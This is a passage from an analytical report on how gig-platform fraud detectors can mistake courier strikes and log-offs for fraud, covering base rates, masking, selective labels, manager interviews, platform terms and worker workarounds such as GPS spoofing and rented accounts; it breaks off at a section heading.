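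In a 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, Stefan Axelsson called overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. The example's 1 percent error rate is not unusually high for such systems. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine learning detectors for intrusions still had false alarm rates of around one in 100. The payment company Stripe does much better with card payments. Its software wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, an engineer there writes in Stripe's *How we built it*. But only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and the software would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught all the fraud, about half its blocks would be wrong.

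The detector in the example still catches 90 of the fraudsters during the protest, but the honest couriers now include protesters. On an ordinary day, a flag is 90 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest courier, but it is only 1.5 times as likely for a fraudster as for a protester. A company that checked its detector in a quiet month would expect about half the flags to be right, and would have no warning that four out of five were wrong on the day of the protest.

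Reviewers who knew about the protest could remove most of the false flags. If they set aside the 300 flags that came only from joining it, 184 would remain, and 90 of those (49 percent) would be correct. This assumes that no fraudster was flagged for the log-off alone.

All these courier figures are made up, including the crucial 60 percent, and Uber's and Grab's published accounts of their detectors give no real figure to replace it. The calculation shows how errors can arise but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

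### Why the size of the protest matters

The share of protesters flagged would depend on how many people took part and on what the detector treats as normal. Bolton and Hand explain that the expected value can come from the account's own past or from similar accounts. These two baselines can give opposite results for the same strike.

A simple detector might treat a value as unusual if fewer than 10 percent of couriers share it. If 5 percent of couriers strike by staying offline for an evening, the detector flags them all, but if 40 percent do, it flags none of them. A detector that compared each courier with their own past would flag the strikers in both cases, because they had worked every evening for two months and then stopped.

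The same thing happens with detectors that measure how many standard deviations an account is from the average. Suppose a share $p$ of couriers work no hours and all the others work a shift of the same length. The strikers are then below the average by

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations. When 5 percent strike, $z$ is 4.4, and when 40 percent strike, it is only 1.2. At the customary cutoff of three, the detector stops flagging strikers once 10 percent of couriers join. By then they have pulled down the average and widened the spread against which the detector measures them. Real shifts vary in length, which would lower $z$ further.

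Zohrevand and Glässer call this effect masking. They report that detectors based on rarity usually work well when anomalies make up 1 to 10 percent of the records, but may fail when they make up more than 30 percent, as can happen when attackers flood a network with traffic. They also describe the reverse effect, swamping, in which a group of odd records makes normal ones look anomalous. If 95 percent of couriers went on strike, the 10 percent rule would flag the few who were working.

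An isolation forest's random cuts also struggle to separate the members of a large group. In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a cluster of anomalies at one end of the data. They proved that for the method to detect every member, the gap between the cluster and the normal records has to grow with the square of the cluster's size. Other things equal, a cluster ten times as large needs a gap about 100 times as wide. But a courier can't work less than zero hours, so the gap in hours doesn't widen as a strike grows. The proof covers only a single feature and clusters that are small compared with the rest of the data, so it doesn't establish the size at which a real strike would escape detection.

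Zheng and colleagues compared the isolation forest with a nearest-neighbor detector, which scores an account by its average distance from the $k$ accounts most like it. The result depends on $k$, which an engineer chooses. If $k$ is 50 and 400 couriers strike, each striker's 50 nearest neighbors can all be other strikers, so nobody looks unusual. If only 20 strike, at least 31 of each striker's 50 neighbors must be couriers who are working, so the strikers can look unusual.

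The choice of peers matters in the same way. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, match each credit card account with others that have behaved similarly, and flag it if it later departs from them. They also discuss what to do when the peer group contains fraud. A strike could similarly distort a courier's peer group. If a courier's closest matches all work in the same neighborhood and join the strike, a courier who also joins will still match them, while one who goes to work will stand out.

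Uber's Risk Entity Watch uses both kinds of baseline, but Settles and colleagues note that this still leaves groups of accounts that behave like each other and unlike the rest. Strikers would probably form such a group, and how the system treated them would depend on the features and algorithm the engineers chose.

A protest by a few dozen people in one district is therefore more likely than a national strike to set off a detector that compares couriers with their peers. Lockstep detection is more likely to catch a larger group, because there are more matching actions to find. If a detector compared each courier with their own history, a large strike would produce thousands of alerts from one city in one evening. The company could hardly overlook that, or claim afterward that it had taken the alerts for unrelated frauds.

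### Why blocking an account can hide the mistake

A company can learn from a false positive only if later evidence shows that the person was honest, but blocking the person may prevent that evidence from existing. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017, using bail as an example. A court finds out whether defendants will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can observe what those kept in jail would have done.

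D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from consulting work for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant who then defaulted, the lender lost money and had a record of the mistake. But it had no repayment data for applicants it turned down, so it could not see when an officer had rejected someone who would have repaid. Those unseen mistakes mostly hurt the applicants.

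Fraud teams also have trouble checking their decisions. Senthil Nathan says in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that when Stripe blocks a payment, "we don't actually know if we got it right". In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains that Stripe estimates its model's accuracy by adding a small amount of randomness to the scoring. This lets through some payments that the model would otherwise have blocked, and the company can see whether customers later dispute them or get refunds.

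A suspended courier makes no deliveries, so the platform gets no new complaints about them and no new clean record. Suppose the platform in the example suspends all 484 people its detector flagged on the day of the protest and enters each suspension as a confirmed fraud, so that every flag counts as correct in its records. If engineers then train a new model on those cases, 300 of the 484 examples of fraud, or 62 percent, will be protesters. The new model will probably learn to treat taking part in a log-off as a typical sign of fraud, and will flag participants in the next log-off with more confidence.

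The selective labels problem is less severe when a company accuses a worker of something that has already happened. A passenger can still dispute last week's trip after the driver loses access, and an investigator can still examine its GPS trace. If a block is temporary, the courier's record resumes when it ends. The problem is worst when a company blocks an account because of what a model predicts the worker will do, since there may be no past act to investigate. An absence on a strike day is a past act, so the company can ask the courier about it, but the answer helps only if someone at the company records it and can lift the block.

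### Where the confusion is strongest

Most fraud for gain requires a transaction, and a strike produces none. According to Bolton and Hand, someone with a stolen card typically spends as much as possible before the owner notices, often on easily resold goods such as small electrical items or jewelry. A fake trip needs a passenger account, a payment and a plausible route. A courier who logs off for the evening leaves none of these traces, and a fraudster who stays offline earns nothing. When a platform checks for payment fraud, a day without activity should therefore count slightly in the courier's favor.

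Protest and misconduct are harder to tell apart when the record shows only absence, refusal, a shared device or synchronized timing.

| Record | Protest that could leave it | Misconduct that could leave it | Information that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | A strike or mass log-off | Abandoning an account after collecting a sign-up bonus | Earlier payments, a public strike call |
| Refusals or cancellations | A boycott of badly paid orders | Accepting orders without intending to deliver them | The pay offered, and whether the courier had accepted the order |
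| Shared device or connection | Organizers logging in from one union office | One person running several accounts | Identity checks, or accounts active in two places at once |
| Synchronized timing | An agreed hour for a strike | One operator controlling many accounts | How long the accounts stay offline, and whether anyone profits |

A shared internet connection can look like fraud even when no one is protesting. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani (2026) reports that Amazon suspended a mother and son who worked on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, from the same house and therefore the same internet address. Amazon had taken the second login for one worker trying to get paid twice for the same research study. It restored the accounts after organizers from the worker group Turkopticon took the case to a manager. Irani argues that such systems treat collaboration as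 collusion. In this case, the shared address fit one cheat and two relatives equally well, and telling them apart required information from outside the data.

Synchronized timing is ambiguous because the data shows coordination but usually not its purpose. Researchers who study social networks face the same problem. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists can be coordinated and entirely authentic, and that researchers have detected coordination well but had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic cases. Log-offs offer fewer clues than posts because they have only a time and a place, with no content to read.

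How long drivers stay offline may help show whether they are striking or trying to trigger a higher fare. In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) studied reports that Uber drivers were switching off their apps together to push up fares. They recorded about 28 million price estimates on 137 routes around the world. At a Washington airport where drivers had reportedly done this, evening fares rose in short, repeated spikes that passenger numbers did not explain, while rush-hour surcharges lasted much longer. They found similar spikes in several other cities, but caution that the pattern does not directly prove drivers caused them. Drivers who want a higher fare have to come back online to collect it, whereas strikers can stay offline all evening, though a strike of only a few minutes would look much the same. Schröder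 and colleagues had to infer what drivers were doing from prices, but a platform has the log-off times and can check who came back when the fare rose.

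## Who decides whether an act is gaming, fraud or protest?

A platform may have the data to work out why a worker logged off, but someone there still has to examine it and decide what to call the log-off. Between July 2023 and April 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews with 17 managers involved in such decisions. The group included data scientists, machine learning engineers, and staff in operations, product management and public affairs. Twelve still worked for a delivery platform, and five had left one within the previous two years. The study divides their accounts into three stages: noticing unusual behavior, framing it (deciding what it is) and acting on it.

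### Noticing and framing

The managers said they often discovered couriers' tactics by luck, and one estimated the delay in finding them at a week or two. They looked for outliers, such as a courier who completed unusually many orders in a short time. They also looked for payments that a courier's deliveries did not explain, and for complaints from different customers about the same courier. They noticed some tactics only after couriers across a whole market had copied them and the company's overall figures changed. A strike is easier to notice, because platforms track the number of couriers online in real time.

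To explain what they had found, managers usually looked for a fault in their own system first. If couriers kept rejecting orders because each rejection raised the fee, the pricing rule might be at fault. If they found no fault, they gathered more evidence. One manager who suspected couriers of faking their location checked whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a cell tower, and how strong the signal was. Another would ask the restaurant whether the courier had picked up the order. Finding out why 300 couriers logged off at seven o'clock would probably be no harder than these checks.

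The managers sorted what they found into gaming, fraud and industrial protest, partly by who was harmed. Gaming meant using a loophole to get more work or better pay, often at the expense of other couriers. For example, couriers faked their GPS position, rented or duplicated accounts, or triggered surge prices, the higher rates an app sets when workers are scarce. Fraud cost the company money directly, as when couriers invented orders with a restaurant's help or kept food they had marked as delivered. Industrial protest covered strikes and demonstrations, which the managers thought harmed customers' experience more than the company's finances.

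These categories don't match the strict meaning of fraud, which would include faking a GPS position to get paid. One manager, describing fraud, spoke of "any anomaly in payment," which could include payments that involved no deception. A colleague in the industry was more careful and said "potentially fraudulent."

Dasgupta and colleagues list coordinated refusals and log-offs as industrial action, but they also describe them as gaming when couriers use them to make the app raise its fees and then log back on to earn the higher rate. By that test, refusing orders is gaming if couriers want a better fee that night and a strike if they want a permanent increase, though they may want both.

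How strictly a company treats these acts also depends on its business plans. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business." Platforms later set up fraud teams, whose targets can conflict with those of country heads who want more orders. A platform could therefore start blocking couriers for something it had ignored for years.

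### What managers do about a strike

The managers' doubts about strikes were mostly about whether workers had announced them. One said that strikes are generally planned, and Dasgupta and colleagues report that managers might not see an unannounced one as legitimate. The machine learning manager who said a company might attribute such a walkout to a competitor's pay knew about other strikes. One, just before Valentine's Day, had cost the company about "13k", which the manager called "peanuts." The manager also said the company stopped releasing new code during a strike because, if the app had crashed, newspapers would have credited the strikers.

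A public affairs manager at one platform said of strikes that "no automated system can fix it", because couriers had decided together to withdraw their service. The remark was about settling strikes, which is a different problem from detecting them. The manager said the company had to find out why the couriers were striking and was open to talking to unions that wanted to work with it. At another platform, a special team took protesting couriers' requests and looked for common ground.

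Platforms also have automatic measures for strikes. One manager described a "circuit breaker" that removes restaurants from the app when there are too few couriers to serve them. It responds only to the shortage, so it would work the same way if the couriers were ill or had gone to a rival. The freeze on new code, by contrast, requires someone to know that a strike is on. Another manager said that during strikes "some algorithms are put on different kind of modes", but the study doesn't report which ones. Changing the mode of the fraud detection system could have prevented false flags. Without that change, the system could have kept flagging strikers while public affairs staff were talking to their union.

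The penalties managers described were mainly for gaming and fraud. The legal team had to approve the disciplinary process, and some platforms took advice from former police officers. One manager said short automatic blocks were meant to make fraud unprofitable. The platform tied these blocks to its bonus scheme, so a couple of violations could cost a courier the whole bonus. None of the managers quoted in the study described penalizing anyone for a strike.

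That is weak evidence that it never happens. Dasgupta and colleagues relied on what managers told them and had no internal records to check it against, and a manager who had punished strikers would have had good reason not to mention it. Only nine of the 89 people they invited on LinkedIn agreed to an interview, and they found the other eight participants through personal contacts and referrals. Ten of the 17 worked, or had last worked, for the same platform, as did all but one of the managers quoted on strikes. The study also covers only food and grocery delivery. It does show that some managers at one large platform recognized strikes and planned for them. If that company's detector misclassified an announced strike, "the system could not tell" would be a poor excuse, and it would be better to ask why nobody had told the people running the detector what the managers knew.

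### What platforms' terms count as fraud

Reviewers also work with written terms that set out what the company may treat as fraud. Uber publishes different versions for different places, and its US food delivery rivals, DoorDash and Grubhub, have their own. Several of these documents include wording that a company could apply to a protest.

| Terms | Wording | Protest it could cover |
|---|---|---|
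| Uber, Brazil | Coordinating an "artificial price change", alone or with others; going online without intending to accept requests, so as to disrupt offers to others | A log-off that raises fares; a refusal of every order |
| Uber, United States and Canada | Actions "intended to disrupt or manipulate" the platform's normal functioning | A log-off or mass refusal, if Uber considers a shortage of workers a disruption |
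| Uber, Seattle | Using the platform "in a manner that is not intended"; cancellations without cause | Most coordinated tactics; canceling accepted orders in protest |
| Uber, Seattle-Tacoma airport | Staying in the driver queue "for reasons other than accepting trips" | Drivers who keep their places in the queue but refuse trips |
| DoorDash | Any action that interrupts or impairs the platform's functionality; causing others to abuse the platform | Possibly organizing a mass log-off |
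| Grubhub | Any action that causes economic harm to the company | Any strike that costs it orders |

Grubhub's wording makes such acts grounds for deactivation but does not label all of them fraud. Its examples are theft, property damage and padding the length of a delivery, so it probably wasn't written with strikes in mind. DoorDash's clause on functionality also mentions servers and networks and appears in the same list as scraping and unauthorized access, which suggests it is aimed at attacks on the software. Neither Uber nor DoorDash names strikes in its list of frauds, but a company that wanted to penalize a strike would not need to write a new rule.

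Refusing an offer is usually allowed. DoorDash tells couriers that they have the right to decline any offer because they are independent contractors. Under Uber's guidelines for the United States and Canada, declining a trip because it doesn't suit the driver is not a violation. The software may switch workers offline after they decline several offers in a row, in case they have stopped working or forgotten to log off. They can go back online whenever they like. This is a harmless way to handle a pattern that could come from a boycott, and it requires no judgment about the worker's motives.

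Both companies are stricter once a worker has accepted an order. DoorDash requires couriers to complete a minimum share of the orders they accept, and those who fall below it may lose their accounts. Uber's Seattle policy goes further and lists cancellations without cause as fraud. Couriers who boycott badly paid orders are therefore safer declining them than accepting and then cancelling, although the customer waits in either case.

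The Brazilian clause on prices comes closest to naming collective action. Uber had already faced the issue in the United States, over reported log-offs at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. A local television station reported on them in May 2019, according to Salon (2019), and by June drivers elsewhere had told similar stories. According to ABC7 News' *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, Lyft responded that "fraudulent behavior" could lead to deactivation. Drive United, a drivers' group, said that drivers were working together "within Uber and Lyft's terms" to cover their basic needs. Uber also referred to "fraudulent behavior at airports", Digital Trends reported.

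The disagreement is about whether drivers deceive anyone by going offline for a few minutes. They really are unavailable during that time, and Uber tells drivers who don't want requests to log off. But they intend to work as soon as the price rises, and passengers then pay more because of a shortage the drivers arranged. In Brazil, Uber has decided the question in its own favor by listing a coordinated price change as fraud whether or not anyone lied. The clause could even cover an ordinary strike, because surge pricing may raise fares when enough drivers log off, even if they stay away all night and never collect the extra money. Its scope depends largely on the word "artificial", which Uber doesn't define.

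Harm to the company's image can also be a reason to remove someone. Uber's Seattle policy lets it suspend an account while it investigates activity "harmful to the Uber brand, business or reputation", and hold back earnings it associates with suspected fraud. In Brazil, Uber may remove people for acts outside the app that damage its brand. A manager in the Dasgupta study said the only effect strikes had on the company was reputational risk, and these clauses cover harm to reputation.

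Irani argues that companies use the word fraud for behavior that is merely inconvenient or costly to them. When she worked at Google in the early 2000s, staff at advertising agencies commonly shared one login to buy ads, and nobody considered it wrong. Google then required a separate login for each person, partly so that it could collect data on individuals. A normal practice became a violation because the company's needs had changed. Her argument applies well to the price clause in Brazil and to Seattle's ban on unintended uses, but not to fake deliveries or false documents, which are also on these lists and which most people would call fraud.

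The company that writes the terms usually also judges whether someone broke them, and it has most of the evidence. The researcher Lior Zalmanson told Good Morning America that only Uber could detect patterns like the airport log-offs with near certainty. Workers in Seattle can appeal, but the appeal goes to Uber, which says its final decision "is not subject to further review."

### Who pays for fraud, and who pays for mistakes

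Platforms have a good argument for acting against fraud, which is that it also harms honest workers. Uber's *Fraud activities*, a page for drivers in the United Kingdom, says that fraud affects "the community at large." Managers told Dasgupta and colleagues the same. A courier who fakes a position near a busy restaurant takes orders away from couriers who are actually waiting there. Fraud also leads to controls that affect everyone, such as regular face scans, closer location tracking and, where couriers have used refusals to raise their pay, a ceiling on fees. Some controls work well. After one platform introduced a two-digit code that customers give the courier at the door, the rate of orders marked as delivered but never received fell by about 90 percent.

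The argument is much weaker for strikes. Strikers give up their own orders, which leaves more for the couriers who work. The company, its customers and the restaurants lose out. Even a coordinated log-off that pushes up fares may benefit other drivers who are online. A platform can object to strikes and log-offs, but it can't easily say that it is protecting honest workers.

Irani replies that Amazon can mistakenly suspend even long-standing Mechanical Turk workers with little consequence for itself, because it has more workers than it needs and turns applicants away. When it screens customers for fraud, by contrast, it has to balance the fraud it might stop against the sales it loses by blocking honest people.

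A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company thinks an account is fraudulent with probability $p$. Leaving a fraudster active costs it $L$, and blocking an honest person costs it $C$. Blocking is the cheaper choice for the company when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

In an invented example, a missed fraud costs a company $100, and blocking an honest customer loses it $300 in future sales. The company should then block a customer only when it is more than 75 percent sure of fraud. If replacing an honest worker costs $5, blocking a worker saves money once the company is about 5 percent sure, even though up to 19 out of 20 workers blocked at that threshold could be innocent. This difference in cost shows why the same company might block workers on much weaker evidence than it requires for customers.

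The worker's lost income doesn't appear in the formula because the company doesn't pay it. Irani suggests that the company should compensate the worker based on past earnings, and add an amount for distress and the time spent getting the account back. If a wrongful block cost the company $300 in compensation as well as the $5, the threshold for workers would rise to 75 percent, about the same as for customers.

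Irani bases her argument on workers' experiences, Amazon's policies and its patents, and has no figures for how sure Amazon is before it suspends someone. Platforms also say they take more care than the formula suggests. In the United Kingdom, Uber says that a specialized team reviews every case, that drivers normally receive up to two warnings, and that it never deactivates an account automatically. If that is accurate, a person at Uber is responsible for every such deactivation there, and the company can't blame a mistake on its software alone.

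A large strike can also temporarily eliminate the surplus of workers. Blocking the strikers would then prolong the shortage, so the platform has more reason to wait until the other couriers are back at work, when losing a few organizers would do it little harm.

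## When is a workaround fraud?

Under a platform's terms, a workaround can count as fraud even if nobody lied. In the ordinary sense, fraud is deception for gain, so a workaround is fraud only if the worker deceived someone to get paid. How serious the act is and what the company should do about it also depend on who loses, whether the workaround fixes a defect in the app, and whether it is a form of protest.

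### One login for one person

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for small online tasks, expects each login to belong to one person. Irani calls this "one login, one body". Employers rarely choose workers individually. They post large batches of tasks, such as transcribing audio or labeling images, and admit anyone with a high enough approval rating. The rating is the share of a worker's past tasks that employers accepted and paid for. It is attached to the login, so it describes a person only if nobody else uses that login.

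Employers who can't check every answer often give the same task to several workers and accept the majority's answer. This works best if the workers don't confer. Suppose three workers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time if they work separately, but only 80 percent if two of them copy the third. Amazon therefore has a legitimate reason to look for people who work together, or for one person using several logins.

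Some workers in India share a login because Amazon turns down their applications for their own without giving reasons. Irani guesses that Indians are less likely to have shopped at Amazon and so lack a history it can check, or that software has learned from employers' past rejections to disfavor workers from India. People without an account take turns on someone else's, keep it busy around the clock and divide the wages. If Amazon finds out, it may suspend the account, and the group loses access to money it has already earned.

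These workers do deceive employers, who see one person's approval rating but get someone else's answers. The loss may be small, since employers can reject poor work without paying for it. It is greater for a researcher who surveys the same account twice and unknowingly gets answers from two people.

Amazon suspended a mother and son for using the same internet address, though they had deceived nobody. It admitted its mistake when it reinstated the mother. She had lost two weeks' earnings, and Amazon gave her a $10 gift card. Irani says this was far less than the mother would have earned, but gives no figure. Irani's source for the case is a personal conversation in 2020.

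In 2018, employers on Mechanical Turk made a similar mistake on a larger scale. A graduate student posted in a Facebook group that more surveys were coming back with nonsense answers and identical locations. Within a week, researchers across the internet feared that workers were using automated scripts and that published papers relied on the answers. The research firm CloudResearch tested this with a range of tasks and found that the odd answers came from people. These workers, often in South Asia, did badly on some tasks that employers had not designed with them in mind, but did better than US workers on tasks that drew on their own cultural knowledge.

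Employers had mistaken unfamiliarity for automation, but the workers may still have been dishonest. Irani doesn't explain the identical locations. Williams and Rani report that online workers in poorer countries use virtual private networks, which disguise where a computer is, to reach better-paid tasks reserved for richer countries. If the workers in 2018 did this, they deceived employers about where they lived, though not about being human.

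Irani says Amazon's rule treats collaboration as collusion because it requires people to work independently and penalizes them for sharing resources. Her description fits the mother and son, and would equally fit people who use the same library or coworking space. It fits shared logins less well, because people who share a login cooperate by presenting themselves as a single worker. Amazon could remove part of their motive for sharing by telling applicants why it rejected them and letting them correct mistakes.

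The rule can also be enforced without suspension. Irani discusses a 2018 patent for software that learns a user's habits, such as the order in which they open apps in the morning, and asks them to prove their identity again when those habits change. Such a check would have taken the mother a few minutes, and she would not have lost two weeks' pay. But it would require much closer surveillance, since the patent covers location and microphone data.

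### Drivers who are not where the app says

At a McDonald's on one of Jakarta's main roads, a dozen or so delivery drivers usually wait in the parking lot. They edge toward its center so the app will register how close they are and give them an order. Even more wait under nearby shelters, using unofficial apps that report their location as the middle of the lot. The researcher Rida Qadri described this scene in a Vice article excerpted in RNT Foundation's *Spoofing GPS in Indonesia to Make Things Work Better* (2021).

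Some drivers for Gojek, an Indonesian ride and delivery company, deceived it by faking their location, which is known as spoofing. But the faked distance was short, and they could still collect the meal. Spoofing also repaired a defect in the company's system, which rewarded drivers for being a few meters closer to the pickup, so motorcycles filled the parking lot. Drivers who waited honestly in the lot got fewer orders because of the spoofing.

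*Seeing like a driver* (Qadri and D'Ignazio, 2022) contrasts the abstract view of Jakarta in the platforms' software with the view that drivers form through experience and relationships. Another abstract of the work, D'Ignazio's *Seeing like a Driver/Seeing like a Platform* (2023), disputes the assumptions that the city is an orderly container of supply and demand and that drivers are interchangeable dots on a map.

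Williams and Rani describe drivers who combined colleagues' updates, weather forecasts, family obligations and Google's record of their movements to work out when and where to drive. The drivers tested ideas and compared results, much as the platform's data scientists do. A driver who plans a day this way deceives nobody, even if the plan defeats the purpose of an incentive.

Qadri and D'Ignazio argue that the drivers' and platforms' views complement each other as well as conflict, and Gojek's app offers an example. Qadri's article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party ‘Tuyul’ Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions*, reports that unofficial apps accepted orders automatically before Gojek added the same feature. Gojek also briefly let drivers filter orders, but drivers said it withdrew the option when too many of them chose the same kinds of orders. Accepting orders automatically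 was no more deceptive in the unofficial apps than in the official one, which differed in that Gojek controlled the feature.

Other drivers used similar apps to get paid for work they hadn't done. For *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’*, Mustika and Savirani interviewed Gojek drivers in Yogyakarta and followed a Telegram group with more than 28,000 members. Some drivers stayed at home while an app made them appear to be working, which helped them qualify for bonuses. Others had friends place orders for them. If such an order went to another driver instead, it could damage that driver's standing with the company.

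Fake orders could baffle an honest driver. South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* describes a scooter driver waiting at a Jakarta station who received a request to deliver a locomotive. A Gojek executive told the newspaper that the company had penalized hundreds of thousands of drivers and customers over fake orders.

Mustika and Savirani treat the drivers' tactics as everyday resistance, because Gojek had cut fares and made bonuses harder to earn while recruiting more drivers. But they concede that resistance, survival and opportunism overlap. Their most extreme example is a man whom police detained with 41 Gojek accounts and more than 8,000 SIM cards. Someone who collects a bonus for a ride that never happened has committed fraud in the ordinary sense, even if the bonus scheme was unfair.

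Gojek's announced penalties for unofficial apps gave drivers time to stop. The company first told them to uninstall the apps. Those who hadn't done so after seven days would lose their bonuses, and after another 21 days they would lose their accounts permanently.

### Phones in trees and paid booking apps

Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) reported that people in the Chicago suburbs were hanging phones in trees outside Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods stores. The drivers involved used Amazon Flex, an app for delivering orders in their own cars. The app offered some urgent orders to nearby phones and could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone in a tree by the door had an advantage over a driver parked a block away.

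As in Jakarta, the trick gave the dispatch system a false location for the driver, but it looked more like a business. Drivers who watched it believed an intermediary was charging others for access to orders, which would break Amazon's rules. A wireless industry consultant suggested the organizers used several phones to avoid detection. Other drivers lost work and complained to Amazon.

Later that week, drivers several miles away began receiving more offers, and the phones near one Chicago store disappeared, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*. A person familiar with the system said Amazon could stop the scheme by changing a few lines of code, for example to exclude phones right beside the store. Deliveries would then take longer, and Amazon had designed the system with speed as its highest priority. Amazon declined to say whether it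 had foiled the scheme. If it did change the code, it protected honest drivers without having to accuse anyone.

Workers can also harm each other without deceiving anyone. In the Italian town of Rieti, riders for the delivery company Glovo had to book their hours in advance, and some paid for an outside app that reserved hours automatically. BusinessLIVE's *‘Digital wild west’ pits low-paid gig workers against one another* (2022) reports that one app, GlovoBot, cost up to 50 euros a month, which a local rider said was one or two days' income. Union leaders said in The Star's *The delivery apps making gig work a ‘digital wild west’* (2022) that about a dozen riders lost their incomes because of such apps.

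Riders who booked this way were real people who intended to work the hours. They gained an unfair advantage, and Glovo could reasonably ban the app, but it is hard to say whom they deceived. In Spain the problem ended when a new law required delivery companies to employ their couriers and Glovo abandoned its booking system.

### Rented accounts

Many couriers in France work through someone else's account. In a 2025 survey of 1,004 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, 74 percent rented an account and 64 percent had no residence permit (Médecins du Monde, *Étude Santé-Course*, 2026). Interviewers approached couriers in public places and at support organizations, so the national figures may differ. Renters paid an average of 528 euros a month, more than a third of the 1,480 euros that couriers in the survey grossed.

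Renting an account usually deceives the platform, which checked the owner's identity, and the customer, who sees the owner's name. But some renters and borrowers are open about it. A woman in Yogyakarta who drove on her husband's account at weekends told Mustika and Savirani that she let customers know who was coming. In other cases, the platform may have known about the arrangement.

In September 2022, couriers, many of them undocumented, protested in Paris after Uber Eats disconnected 2,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. Police counted 350 people and the organizers 500, according to Africanews (2022). Since the disconnections came first, they were not retaliation for the protest. The Local reported that Uber Eats audited its roughly 60,000 accounts in France after signing a charter with the government. The company said couriers could appeal.

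One courier from Ivory Coast said he had worked for Uber like this for three years, and that the company knew his profile photo didn't match the identity card. Another had worked through the pandemic lockdowns. If Uber knew, the couriers had not deceived it, and it had tolerated the practice while it needed them. Only the couriers' statements support the claim that Uber knew, though a company that holds both pictures can compare them.

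The strongest objection to account rental is safety. A background check protects customers only if the person who passed it makes the delivery. Fortune (2024) reported that Stephen Jenkinson, a British customer, could not seek compensation from Deliveroo for an injury because the rider was a substitute for the account holder. That rider had the right to work in Britain, so the case shows that an arrangement the company permits can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Fortune also described a boy, Leo, who began renting a Deliveroo account at 15 and died at 17 while riding a rented motorbike.

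Workers who rent accounts are often the victims. Three in ten told the French interviewers that an account owner had abused them economically, for example by withholding pay, confiscating documents or threatening to report them. Williams and Rani found a similar imbalance in online work, where someone who buys an account bears the whole loss if the platform deactivates it.

Account rental can also be unfair to workers who follow the rules. During the pandemic, one Yogyakarta driver used two accounts to collect two daily bonuses. Another driver bought a neglected account for about $115, built up its standing, and sold it for $215. But some people who rented accounts could not register because they lacked a local identity card.

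The clearest case of fraud comes from Massachusetts, where Thiago De Souza Prado and others used stolen driver's licenses and social security numbers to open driver accounts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme*. Prado rented out some of the accounts and collected money for "ghost rides" that never happened. In December 2023 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison. The department estimates that the wider scheme used the identities of more than 2,000 people. Many of the renters could not pass background checks because they had no social security number, not because of a violent past.

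In 2026, French support groups filed a human trafficking complaint against Uber Eats and Deliveroo, arguing that couriers depend on the platforms completely and have to accept any conditions, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026) reports. Uber Eats said the complaint had no basis, and Deliveroo strongly contested it. In the French survey, nine out of ten undocumented couriers said they would stop doing this work full time if they received papers. Better identity checks would take away their income, and they would still lack the papers they need to open accounts instead of renting them.

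### Which practices are fraud

| Practice | Who is deceived | Who loses | Does it repair a defect? | Fraud in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives working on one connection | Nobody | Nobody | There is none to repair | No |
| Sharing one login | Employers | Some employers | It gets around unexplained rejections | Yes, but often minor |
| Waiting in a shelter near the set location | The platform | Drivers in the parking lot | Yes | Yes, but minor |
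| Hanging phones in trees | The platform | Other drivers | No, it exploits one | Yes |
| Paying for a booking app | Nobody, on the facts known | Riders who don't pay | Only for those who pay | No, but unfair |
| Claiming bonuses for imaginary rides | The platform | The platform, sometimes other drivers | No | Yes |
| Renting out a genuine account | Customers, and the platform unless it knew | Customers, renters, other workers | It gets around entry rules | Usually |
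| Opening accounts with stolen identities | The platform and customers | The people whose identities were stolen | No | Yes |

None of these practices is an open protest, although several arise from grievances. A false location works only as long as the company doesn't notice it, whereas a strike has to be noticed to work. In practice, a platform can tell them apart by whether workers announce what they are doing, as strikers usually do and people who fake rides do not.

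Platforms can often use delivery records to distinguish minor deception from serious fraud. If a driver fakes a location while waiting in a shelter but then delivers the meal, the records show a pickup and a completed delivery, which they wouldn't if the driver had stayed at home and invented the trip. A detector that looks only for false locations may flag both drivers, but the company has these records and decides whether each driver gets a warning or a permanent ban.

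## What happens when workers use the pay algorithm's rules together?

If an app raises its offer whenever a courier declines an order, or raises fares when drivers are scarce, workers who act together can push up their pay without faking a location or inventing a trip. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) collected 30 cases of people acting together on the systems that manage or rank them. The two that bear most directly on pay are a campaign to refuse low-paying DoorDash orders and log-offs meant to trigger Uber's surge pricing.

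### Refusing every order under $7

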